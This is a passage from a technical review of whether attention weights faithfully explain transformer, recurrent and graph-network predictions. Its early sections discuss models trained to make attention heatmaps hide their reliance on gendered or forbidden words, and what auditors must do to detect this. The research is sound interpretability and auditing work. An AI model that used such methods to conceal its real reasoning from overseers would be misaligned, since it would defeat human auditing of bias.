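For BERT, Pruthi and colleagues tried to stop forbidden and permitted words from exchanging information by preventing them from attending to each other in any layer. Only a special classification token, whose final vector determines the prediction, could attend to both groups, and no word could attend to it. The model still reached over 90% accuracy on sentiment. Habacker, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Reproducing Learning to Deceive With Attention-Based Explanations*, learned from the original team that the penalty on attention to forbidden words applied only to the last of the twelve layers. In the first eleven, the classification token could collect what it needed from those words,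 so the residual connection could carry this information to the end. An auditor who looked at earlier layers might have noticed this, unless the developer had extended the penalty to them.

Habacker and colleagues repeated the experiments with five random seeds each, except for those on the reference letters, which were private. They reproduced the original results, including those for BERT with the original code. In their reimplementation of BERT, strong penalties lowered accuracy on the sentiment task from about 91% to between 85% and 86%. Pruthi and colleagues had suspected that the smaller models failed on this task because they had too few parameters, but making the vectors up to four times as long made no difference. Habacker and colleagues think the task is harder because every word of the review is forbidden, so no permitted word is relevant to the answer.

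### What three readers concluded

To test whether the heatmaps would mislead people, Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students predictions from three recurrent models that classify biographies by occupation, with the attention highlighted. All three models were about 96% accurate and relied on gender. Each student saw 50 biographies per model and answered whether gender had influenced the prediction. After each set, they rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words captured the factors behind the predictions.

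| Model | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Trust in the highlights (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 3.00 |
| Adversary with Wiegreffe and Pinter's KL term | 0% | 1.00 |
| Penalty on gender words | 0% | 2.67 |

The adversary's attention weights hid the role of gender, but nobody found them convincing as an explanation. In most biographies, the adversary put all its attention on one uninformative word, which the KL term encourages. The penalised model kept its attention on words such as "medicine", which look like good reasons for calling someone a physician.

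The study had only three readers, so the gap between 3.00 and 2.67 amounts to a single point from one person. Habacker and colleagues did not repeat the study because they thought such a small sample would add nothing. The answers about gender are more reliable, since the readers agreed almost perfectly and the contrast was 66% against 0%. People would also be unlikely to detect a reliance on gender from highlights that never include a gendered word.

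### What follows for ordinary models

Madsen, Meade and colleagues object that a model with a different training objective is a different model, so results about it cannot measure the faithfulness of attention in ordinary classifiers. This objection is strong against Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary. The adversary refutes an explanation method only if the same predictions imply the same reasoning, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified and Lyu and colleagues rejected. An adversary that stores its evidence in other hidden states reasons differently from the ordinary classifier, so faithful heatmaps for the two models should differ.

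The evidence from the deceptive models does not depend on that assumption. Their accuracy figures show, without any comparison of reasoning, that the heatmaps misrepresent the models that produced them. This refutes the general rule that a word with little attention had little influence, but it does not show how often the rule fails in models that were not trained to break it. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that even if ordinary attention weights do offer some insight, relying on it requires knowing the model's training objective.

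Some evidence suggests that ordinary training can have the same effect by accident. Habacker and colleagues ran the original code with no penalty and found that BERT gave the film review only 17.4% of its attention in the last layer, averaged over heads, although the review was the only source of evidence and accuracy was 91.8%. On the same task, Pruthi and colleagues had measured 59.0%, and the reimplementation gave 68.7%, both at nearly the same accuracy. A heatmap from the 17.4% run would have led readers to badly underestimate how much the model relied on the review.

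A well-meant change to the model can also weaken the link between attention weights and words. Meister and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function that sets many weights to exactly zero, which some developers prefer because the heatmaps are easier to read. On IMDb, this lowered the correlation between the transformer's attention and the gradients of the words from 0.67 to 0.44, but for the recurrent model on SST, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.45.

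Madsen, Meade and colleagues proposed a different test for ordinary classifiers. They mask the 10% of words with the highest weights, retrain the model on the masked texts, compute new weights and mask the next 10%. They recompute the weights because the retrained model can switch to redundant words that had low weights at first. If performance drops faster than with random masking, they count the weights as faithful to some degree. Across eight datasets, the outcome depended on both the task and the model. But their test also retrains the model, so a version of their own objection applies to it. A drop in performance shows that the masked words were informative about the answer, much as Wiegreffe and Pinter's diagnostic does, but it doesn't show whether the first model relied on them.

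Heavy attention on gendered words gives an auditor a reason to investigate, since a developer is unlikely to train a model to look more biased than it is. Low attention on those words does not show that the model ignores them, because a developer can produce it by adding one term to the loss, with little or no drop in accuracy. Setting the weights on gendered words to zero and checking whether the predictions change is not enough either. The recurrent gender model would have passed that test, with over 99% of its predictions correct, although it depended entirely on pronouns. The auditor has to change the words themselves before the model processes them, for instance by replacing "Ms." with "Mr." and "she" with "he", and compare the predictions. This requires access to the model, so heatmaps supplied by the developer are not enough.

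## What attention weights leave out in transformers

In the recurrent gender classifier, pronouns still affected the predictions after Pruthi and colleagues set the pronouns' attention weights to zero, because neighbouring hidden states contained the same information. The same can happen in every transformer layer after the first, because the weights there apply to vectors that earlier layers have already mixed.

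### Mixed tokens

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much BERT mixes information between tokens. They ran 408 short texts, averaging 58 tokens, through the model and calculated how strongly each hidden vector responds to a small change in each input token. A token's share is the size of its gradient divided by the sum of the gradient sizes for all tokens. The token at a vector's own position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. By the last two layers, some other token had a larger share at 30% of positions.

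A heatmap of BERT's last layer labels each vector with a word that typically contributes between 11% and 14% of that vector. Even so, when Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from last-layer vectors back to input vectors, it picked out the right token from the same text 93% of the time. A vector can therefore clearly identify its original word and still consist mostly of context, and the attention weight on that position doesn't show whether the head used the word or the context.

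### Different weights with the same output

Joshi and colleagues prove that different attention weights can produce the same weighted average in a long text, and an earlier paper by Brunner and colleagues contains a similar result. BERT's value vectors have length 64, so for a text of 128 tokens, each row of attention weights can vary in at least 63 dimensions without changing the weighted average.

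Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the head's output, and called the remainder effective attention. In their data, effective attention was identical to raw attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and the correlation between the two weakened as texts grew longer. Raw attention in BERT's middle layers peaks at the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, but effective attention has no such peak.

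*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof ignores how the model generates the weights. Queries and keys of limited length cannot produce every possible table of weights, so the model may be unable to produce some of the alternatives. Like Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights that no scoring function produced, this one reduces the number of alternatives but doesn't show that the model's own weights describe what reached the output. Effective attention comes closer to describing that, but its values can be negative and need not sum to one, which Naim and Asher tried to fix. Computing it also requires the value vectors as well as the attention weights.

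### Large weights on short vectors

The separator token lost its peak for a simple reason, which Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, examined directly. They wrote the output of a head for token i as

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)

where f(x_j) is the vector of token j after multiplication by the value matrix and the head's part of the output matrix. Since a long vector can make up for a small weight, as in Pruthi and colleagues' gender task, Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of the whole term, ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖, instead of the weight alone.

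In 992 passages from Wikipedia, the length of the vector f(x) ranged from 0.96 to 12.66 within one of BERT's heads. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separator tokens, so heads that gave separators more weight tended to get shorter vectors from them. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Clark and colleagues had found in 2019 that changing the large weights on separators hardly affected BERT's predictions. They suggested that a head attends to separators when it has nothing to collect, which is consistent with the short vectors.

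Rarer words also had longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but rarity had almost no correlation with the attention weight (0.06). In a translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues extracted more accurate word alignments from vector norms than from attention weights.

The norm of a weighted vector is the attention weight times the vector's length, so it ignores direction. If two tokens each have a weight of 0.5 and their vectors are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), each weighted vector has a norm of 1.5, but their sum is zero. A long vector may also point in a direction that later layers don't use. The norm describes one averaging step better than the weight alone does, but it does not explain the prediction.

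### Information that bypasses attention

A head adds its output to the token's existing vector through the residual connection. The head's attention weights sum to one whether that addition is large or negligible, so they don't show its size. If the existing vector has length 10, a head that adds a vector of length 0.2 can have the same heatmap as one that adds a vector of length 20. The feed-forward network then transforms the result at each position and may amplify or cancel what attention added, which the weights also don't show.

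In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied Claude models at Anthropic. They split the influence of one layer on the next into the parts that pass through attention, the feed-forward network and the residual connection. Attention weights appear only in the attention part, where they multiply a term for what the head copies.

An experiment with fixed attention weights shows that these omissions matter. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) stored a model's attention weights for a text, altered the tokens and ran the model again with the stored weights. Several attribution methods still identified the influential tokens better than raw attention did, so shifts in the weights when the text changes cannot fully explain why some tokens with high weights had little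 effect.

### Attention sinks in language models

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" for a token that draws a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. The most common example is the first token of a text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, adds that a token with a high weight is a sink only if its contribution is small by comparison.

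In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted the heads in which the first token received more than 0.3 of the attention, averaged over positions. Evenly spread attention would give it about 0.07 in a text of 64 tokens. The table shows the share of heads above the threshold for three kinds of input.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
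|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Attention sinks form even when the text is meaningless. In three of the models, they disappear when every token is the same, because every position then has the same hidden vector and attention spreads over all positions.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, applied a stricter threshold of 0.8 to the Llama 3.1 models. The share of heads above it was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% in the one with 70 billion and 78% in the one with 405 billion. In a typical prompt, almost 80% of attention in the largest model went to the token that marks the beginning of the text.

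Attention heads can put large weights on tokens that contribute little to their output, at least partly because of the softmax. It makes the weights sum to one, so a head must assign its full weight even when no token is relevant. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the beginning token the shortest, so the head's output is small unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

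Gu and colleagues tested this explanation by training small models with an extra slot in every head. The slot had a learned key, but they fixed its value vector at zero, so any weight on it added nothing to the head's output. The slot became the sink in 73% of heads, the first token was no longer a sink, and the models predicted text as well as they did without the slot. In a model with 1 billion parameters, they also replaced the softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to one. The share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2.5%, and the prediction loss was slightly higher (3.10 instead of 3.07). *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports no sinks in models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens with an added gate that can scale down a head's output, so sinks are not inevitable in large models.

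Because of sinks, a high attention weight doesn't show that a word is important, but the model still depends on the sink token. Barbero and colleagues trained small models on text that always started with the beginning token. Removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, which means much worse predictions. Both attention and leave-one-out importance would therefore be high for this token. But the token is the same in every text, so their agreement can't explain why the model answered one question differently from another.

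Barbero and colleagues argue that the model needs a way to limit mixing between tokens. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if the beginning token was missing.

Some analysts delete the sink and rescale the other weights to sum to one. This makes the heatmap readable but discards information about whether the head was active. Suppose one head gives 0.95 to the sink and 0.04 to "waste", while another gives 0.10 to the sink and 0.72 to "waste". After rescaling, "waste" has a weight of 0.8 in both heads, although its original weight was 18 times as large in the second.

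Attention sinks can occur on tokens other than the first. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found them on language tags and punctuation in a translation model. Some high-weight tokens that look like sinks also carry content. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) studied models that process images and text. In most of those with sinks, sink tokens took between 29% and 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the output vector. In Gemma-4, however, their value vectors were of ordinary size and the model depended on them. *BOS Summary* (2026) likewise cites an analysis in which the sink encodes information about the whole input. Attention weights look alike whether or not a sink carries content, so distinguishing the two cases requires examining the value vectors or intervening on the model.

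### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema tried to repair the weights by tracing them back to the input tokens. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), Abnar and Zuidema first average the heads of each layer into one table W. To represent the residual connection, they then average this table with the identity matrix I, which gives each token a weight of one on itself:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

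Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices across layers. Each entry of the product sums the values of all paths from a position in the last layer to an input token, where a path's value is the product of the weights along it. The same method can also be applied along the edges of a message-passing network.

A hypothetical two-layer model takes "not good" as input and predicts from a classification token. Each row of this table gives one token's attention weights.

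| Attending token | "not" | "good" | Classification token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not", layer 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "good", layer 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Classification token, layer 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Classification token, layer 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In the second layer, the classification token ignores "not" and attends mostly to "good". But by then the vector at "good" contains a lot of "not". After averaging with the identity, the classification token's row in layer 2 becomes (0, 0.4, 0.6), and the rows of "good" and the classification token in layer 1 become (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Rollout combines them:

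0.4 × (0.4, 0.6, 0) + 0.6 × (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) = (0.22, 0.30, 0.48)

Attention flow uses the same matrices but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. An input token's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and the classification token in the last layer. A single path carries only as much as its narrowest pipe. For "not", the path through "good" carries min(0.4, 0.4) = 0.4 and the path through the classification token carries min(0.6, 0.1) = 0.1, for a total of 0.5. In deeper models, paths share pipes, so the calculation needs a maximum-flow algorithm.

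| Input token | Raw weight, layer 2 | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| "good" | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Classification token | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.6 |

Both methods recover "not". Flow scores do not have to sum to one, and they tend to be similar for all the important tokens, as Abnar and Zuidema also observed.

They tested the methods on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. For 2,000 sentences, they replaced each token in turn with a placeholder and compared the effect on the prediction with the methods' scores for the classification token.

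| Rank correlation with the effects | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The improvement is large in the last layer, but raw attention in the first layer, where the tokens have not yet mixed, did almost as well as the best rollout. On DistilBERT, a larger model that classified film reviews, the last-layer correlations with gradients were only 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

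Rollout still leaves out value vectors and feed-forward layers, and it assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection. Under this assumption, every token contributes at least 50% of its own vector after one layer, while Brunner and colleagues measured a median of 30.6% in BERT using gradients. Rollout can also overstate the contribution of attention sinks. If every token puts 0.8 of its attention on the first token in each layer, rollout gives the first token a 64% share of every other token's vector after two layers and 99.4% after ten, even if the first token's value vector is zero.

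Abnar and Zuidema warned that attention rollout and attention flow both favour early tokens in models that mask later ones, and recommended correcting for this. *AtMan* (2023) tested an adapted version of rollout on such a generative model. On questions about a text, rollout's average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan's own method, which changes attention scores and measures the effect on the output. Flow required too much computation to test on large models, because doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by up to 16.

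Newer results place rollout in the middle or lower among explanation methods. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compared eight methods on a model that answers questions about images. On questions the model answered correctly, rollout came fifth in a test that added the highest-scoring tokens first and sixth in the matching test that removed them. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), a method that passes the answer's score back through the network was more faithful than rollout on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) keeps the method but states that it describes propagation under the rollout rule, not how the hidden vectors change. Rollout and flow still use the attention weights as the explanation, after combining them by a fixed rule that the model itself does not follow.

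### Weighting attention by gradients

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that attention rollout does not depend on the class being explained. For a review, it produces the same heatmap whether one asks what makes it negative or what makes it positive.

Gradients supply the missing connection to the output. In the recurrent classifier, the gradient of the raw score θ · c with respect to the weight α_t is θ · h_t, so multiplying weight and gradient gives

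α_t (θ · h_t)

which is exactly what token t adds to the raw score. For "what a waste", the three products are −0.245 for "what", 0.090 for "a" and −2.660 for "waste", and they sum to the raw score of −2.815. Unlike the weights, the products show that "a" slightly favours a positive review.

In a deep transformer, the gradient describes only small changes to the attention weights, and the products of weight and gradient no longer have to add up to the score. These products can still be better explanations than the weights alone, as in Liu and colleagues' test on image questions. *GMAR* (2025) adds gradients to rollout for image models by weighting each head based on its gradient before combining the layers. All these methods use attention as one factor, and the gradient determines how much it counts and in which direction.

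### Learning how much each head counts

Gradients require a backward pass for every explanation. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learned once for each model which heads to rely on. Their method, AT2, scores a source s, such as a token or a sentence in the prompt, by

τ(s) = Σ_l Σ_h θ_lh a_lh(s)

where a_lh(s) is the attention that head h in layer l gives to the source, averaged over the tokens of the response. Each head has one coefficient θ_lh, which makes 1,024 coefficients for Llama-3.1-8B.

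To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 prompts with responses. For each prompt, they blocked a random half of the tokens 32 times. They then adjusted the coefficients until the total score of the remaining tokens correlated as closely as possible with how likely the model still was to give its original response. This takes about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the model, but new responses can then be scored without blocking any more tokens. Even if the attention weights have to be recomputed, scoring takes less than half the time of one run.

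In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the shortest field goal in an American football report. A head in layer 19 attended to the distances "27", "21" and "25", while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaging attention across all heads gave the highest score to an arbitrary token. AT2 highlighted words related to the answer.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a reasoning model from DeepSeek. They removed the five highest-scoring sources and checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 beat gradients and averaged attention, and roughly matched a method that uses many ablations to fit a new model of the effects for every response. It worked about as well with coefficients learned from general instructions as with those learned from the task itself. Using AT2 to select passages for a question-answering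 task also improved the model's answers.

The comparison favours AT2 somewhat, because AT2 was trained on the same kind of ablation used in the tests, while gradients and averaged attention had no such tuning. The ablations also prevent the model from attending to a source, a condition the model's training may not have covered. And because the score is a sum over sources, it cannot represent interactions such as the one between "not" and "good", a limit that Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Still, unlike raw heatmaps, AT2 has scores that are meant to predict specified effects, and those predictions are checked on new texts. It turns attention weights into an explanation by using coefficients fitted to ablations.

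### Why a head attends where it does

Kamath and colleagues studied what causes attention weights, whereas the work discussed so far studied their effects. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku read a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". An earlier analysis had traced this to attention on "Sally". Kamath and colleagues did not consider that a useful explanation, because it doesn't explain why the model attended to that word.

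Their method uses sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite a hidden vector as a sum of a few recurring directions, called features. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is active. An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so it splits into one term for every pair of features:

s = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (W_Q f_i · W_K g_j) + terms for bias and error

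where f_i and g_j are the features at the attending and the attended position, and a_i and b_j their strengths. For "Sally", the large terms showed heads looking for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the feature for such names in the keys of the relevant heads, the model continued with other typical names for aunts.

Averaging attention over heads can also hide which heads attend to a word. The model answers yes when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and no when asked whether it is red. Both answers depend on information from "banana", but different heads carry it. One group attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. Replacing a feature for "yellow" with one for "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from yes to no. A single heatmap averaged over the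 heads would shade "banana" much the same for both answers.

The method explains attention scores, but each position's weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. In "what a waste", raising the score of "what" from 1 to 4 would reduce the weight of "waste" from 0.665 to 0.117 without changing the score of "waste". Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position but have no automatic way to find which competing positions matter. In the "Sally" example, they had to alter between 3% and 10% of all heads. They attribute the need to alter so many to later heads compensating for the changed ones. When they froze the other heads' attention, altering fewer than half as many heads was enough.

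In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) address the same question by splitting the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable components. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers a related tool from Fudan University for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. In this line of work, attention weights are part of the behaviour that needs explaining, not the explanation or its raw material.

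## Which arguments carry over from tokens to nodes and edges

Arguments about the averaging step apply to graph attention networks as they do to the recurrent classifier. The rest of Jain and Wallace's case has to be checked premise by premise, because a node usually has far fewer neighbours than a review has words, GAT computes its scores in a more restricted way, and deleting an edge disturbs the model differently from deleting a word.

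### Alternative weights for one node

The exclusivity argument needs alternative weights that leave the prediction unchanged. In the last layer of a GAT with one head, a node with d neighbours has d + 1 weights, counting the one on itself. As in text, keeping the probabilities of K classes fixed puts K conditions on the weights, including that they sum to one. If only a softmax follows the average, the number of free dimensions is

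d + 1 − K

A Cora paper with four neighbours has five attention weights, one for each neighbour and one for itself. Because Cora has seven topics, another set of weights would have to meet seven conditions to give the same probabilities. In general, no other set does, unlike for a long review. A paper generally needs at least seven neighbours before its weights can change without changing the probabilities. In ogbn-arxiv, a larger citation network with 40 classes, it needs at least 40.

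However, Jain and Wallace allowed outputs to differ slightly, by a TVD of up to 0.01 for classification. This tolerance can matter more than the count, d + 1 − K. For example, if a node has two neighbours and there are three classes, the count is zero.

| Node | Raw scores for the three classes | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| The node itself | (8, 0, 0) | 0.8 |
| Neighbour A | (7, 1, 0) | 0.1 |
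| Neighbour B | (7, 0, 1) | 0.1 |

No other weights reproduce the output exactly, but putting all the weight on B changes it by a TVD of only 0.0025, even though the JSD between the two sets of weights is 0.53. No weighting of these three nodes brings the probability of the first class below 0.996.

This situation should be common in homophilous graphs, where linked nodes mostly share a label and often have similar vectors. If the vectors are identical, every weighting gives the same answer. The exclusivity argument therefore also applies to graphs, although a small neighbourhood has alternative weights because its members are alike, not because there are many of them, as with tokens in a long text. A heatmap that highlights one of four near-identical neighbours exaggerates that neighbour's importance.

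Adding heads also restores some freedom. If the last layer averages the outputs of H heads, the count becomes Hd + 1 − K, where d is the number of neighbours and K is the number of classes. With eight heads, four neighbours and seven classes, the count is 26.

### One set of weights for many targets

Earlier layers add further freedom. In a two-layer GAT, the prediction for one target depends on the first-layer weights of the target and of all its neighbours. If each of these five nodes has four neighbours, one head has 25 first-layer weights. Five sums and six conditions on the output leave 14 free dimensions, even with the last layer's weights fixed. (This count holds for small changes and assumes that no condition is redundant.)

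But these weights also affect other targets, because a node's first-layer weights shape its new vector, which all its neighbours then use. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, show that an edge can also enter the computation for a single target several times. In their two-layer example, the edge from node 40 to node 27 contributes to node 27 directly in the last layer, and again through the vector that node 27 passes to itself.

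In text, an adversary can change the attention weights for one review without affecting other reviews. On a graph, first-layer weights that preserve one node's prediction may change its neighbours' predictions. Suppose the alternative weights must preserve the predictions for all n nodes, and nodes have d neighbours on average. One first-layer head then has n(d + 1) weights, subject to n constraints that each node's weights sum to 1 and n(K − 1) conditions on the outputs. That leaves d + 1 − K free dimensions per node, the same as in the last layer, so a single first-layer head no longer gives the adversary extra freedom, although eight heads still do.

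Pruthi and colleagues object to adversarial attention weights for text because nobody would rely on weights the model never produces. The objection is stronger when adversarial weights are sought separately for each node, since two nodes may require different values for the same first-layer weight. A fair test would involve finding one set of adversarial weights for the whole graph, or training a second model to produce it, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did for text.

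### A ranking that ignores the target

The 2018 scoring function further limits which weights a GAT can produce. Splitting the parameter vector a into one half for the target i and one for the neighbour j gives

s_ij = LeakyReLU(t_i + r_j), where t_i = a₁ᵀW h_i and r_j = a₂ᵀW h_j

For a given target, t_i is the same for every neighbour. LeakyReLU and the softmax both preserve order, so the neighbour with the largest r_j always gets the largest weight. Any two targets with the same neighbours therefore rank them identically. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, call this static attention.

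The target can affect only how sharply the weights differ. The table shows three neighbours with r_j = 2, 1 and 0, assuming that LeakyReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 and leaving out the target's weight on itself.

| t_i | Neighbour A (r = 2) | Neighbour B (r = 1) | Neighbour C (r = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| −1 | 0.599 | 0.220 | 0.180 |
| −3 | 0.402 | 0.329 | 0.269 |

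Any positive t_i gives the same weights as in the first row, because it raises all three scores equally and cancels out in the softmax.

GATv2 applies LeakyReLU before the vector a:

s_ij = aᵀ LeakyReLU(W[h_i ‖ h_j])

Now each component of the combined vector passes through LeakyReLU separately, so the target can determine which components shrink. Suppose neighbour A contributes (1, 0) to this vector, neighbour B contributes (0, 1), and a = (1, 1). A target that contributes (0, −2) gives A a score of 0.6 and B a score of −0.2. A target that contributes (−2, 0) reverses the two scores. If the model added the components before applying LeakyReLU, as in the 2018 form, A and B would tie for both targets.

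Brody and colleagues built a task that requires such reversals. Each node in one group carries a letter and a number, each node in a second group carries only a letter, and every node in the second group has an edge to every node in the first. The model has to find the number that belongs to each letter. GAT could not fit the training data with one head, and with eight heads it could but did poorly on new graphs. GATv2 with one head solved the task perfectly, even with 100 letters.

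With static attention, a dark edge in a heatmap is weaker evidence about the target than it appears to be. Suppose that a paper on proteins and a paper on robots both cite the same three papers. A one-head GAT must rank the three identically for both, so the heatmap cannot show which of them was most relevant to the robot paper. The weights still correctly describe the averaging step, but they reflect a general rating of each cited paper. When a heatmap averages several heads, its ranking can differ between targets, because each head has its own ranking and a target may sharpen the weights in one head more than in another.

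The shared ranking also strengthens the objection to inserted weights, because a one-head GAT cannot produce some adversarial weights, such as those that swap the order of two shared neighbours for one target but not for another.

Some researchers prefer the 2018 form. According to Brody and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues noticed in 2018 that GAT preserves order and considered this an advantage. In *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) write that GATv2 sacrifices the interpretability of the original attention, but they give no argument for this. A single global ranking is easier to summarise and may suit some data. Petar Veličković, the lead author of GAT, agreed that older datasets such as Cora might contain nodes that are important to all the others. But GATv2 is better for explaining the prediction for a particular node, because its ranking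 can depend on that node.

### Do graph models need attention?

Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a task is a poor test of attention if uniform weights do just as well. *Graph Attention Networks* (2017) had already included such a comparison. On graphs of interacting proteins, GAT scored 0.973 and the same network with constant weights scored 0.934. This drop of 0.039 equals the one Wiegreffe and Pinter found on anaemia records, so learned weights clearly helped on the protein graphs.

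Brody and colleagues compared attention networks with other kinds of network. This is a less direct test because the designs differ in more than their weights. The table shows the best result for each type on four datasets. The measures differ between datasets, but higher is always better.

| Dataset and task | Average number of neighbours | Best model without attention | GAT | GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
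| ogbn-proteins, node labels | 597 | 77.68 | 78.63 | 79.52 |
| ogbn-products, node labels | 50.5 | 78.97 | 79.04 | 80.63 |
| ogbl-citation2, missing links | 20.7 | 80.44 | 79.84 | 80.33 |
| ogbl-collab, missing links | 8.2 | 48.10 | 42.37 | 42.85 |

They suggest that attention is most useful when a node has many neighbours. The table fits this idea, but the two datasets with the most neighbours are also the two where the task is to predict node labels, so the type of task could explain the pattern instead. If the suggestion is right, it is a problem for heatmaps, because nodes with many neighbours also have the most free dimensions, so attention would help most where alternative weights are easiest to find.

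#### When features are noisy

Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues (2022) asked in *Graph Attention Retrospective* when attention can distinguish useful edges from useless ones. They analysed random graphs with two classes of nodes, in which nodes of the same class share an edge with probability p and nodes of different classes with probability q. In the simplest version, which *Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial* (2024) also uses, each node has one numerical feature, equal to μ for one class and −μ for the other, plus random noise with standard deviation σ.

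If μ is large enough compared with σ, a suitable two-layer scoring function can identify every edge that joins different classes. When p is larger than q, it gives those edges almost no weight, and the model classifies every node correctly. But the graph is unnecessary then, because the sign of each node's own feature is enough to classify it correctly.

If the noise is larger, every scoring function that relies on the two nodes' features makes mistakes. With κ = μ/σ, it misjudges at least

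2Φ_c(κ)²

of the edges between classes, where Φ_c(κ) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds κ. This is 5% for κ = 1 and 19% for κ = 0.5. Fountoulakis and colleagues also prove that most of the weights in the 2018 GAT then stay within a constant factor of uniform. A constant factor could still be visible on a heatmap, but in their simulations the weights lay close to uniform.

In these graphs, the weights therefore identify the right edges most reliably when the model does not need the edges. Attention does have one clear benefit when p and q are equal. The edges then carry no information about class, so plain averaging mixes the two classes, while attention can ignore the neighbours that look different. The theory covers a single attention layer and two classes, so its results may not hold for deeper networks.

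The analysis also gives an example of alternative weights that work for a whole graph. When the features are clear, the model classifies every node correctly at two different settings of one scaling parameter. One setting spreads the weight almost evenly over neighbours of the same class, while the other concentrates it on the node itself and on any neighbours whose features indicate that class at least as clearly as the node's own. Both sets of weights come from a working scoring function, which Jain and Wallace's search did not require.

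Trained networks often have nearly uniform weights too. *A Regularized Attention Mechanism for Graph Attention Networks* (2018) reports that GAT gave almost equal weights within most neighbourhoods, especially small ones. *Heterophily-Aware Graph Attention Network* (2023) reports that the weights of both GAT and GATv2 were very close to those of plain averaging. A heatmap that rescales its colours to the darkest edge would make such small differences look important.

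#### Attention that selects nodes

*Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Knyazev, Taylor and Amer, 2019) studies attention over nodes instead of edges. Its models classify whole graphs and drop every node whose attention weight is below a threshold. In one task the model counts the green nodes, so the correct weights are known. The table gives the accuracy of one type of network without attention, with attention learned only from the task, and with attention trained on the correct weights.

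| Test graphs | No attention | Learned attention | Attention trained on correct weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, same sizes as in training | 96% | 94% | 100% |
| Colours, larger graphs | 71% | 13% | 96% |
| Colours, larger graphs with new colours | 26% | 11% | 89% |
| Handwritten digits with noise | 55% | 51% | 85% |

Attention can therefore be very useful, but ordinary training often failed to find the right weights, and its success depended heavily on the random starting values. On the colour task, accuracy approached 100% only when the attention ranked the nodes almost perfectly.

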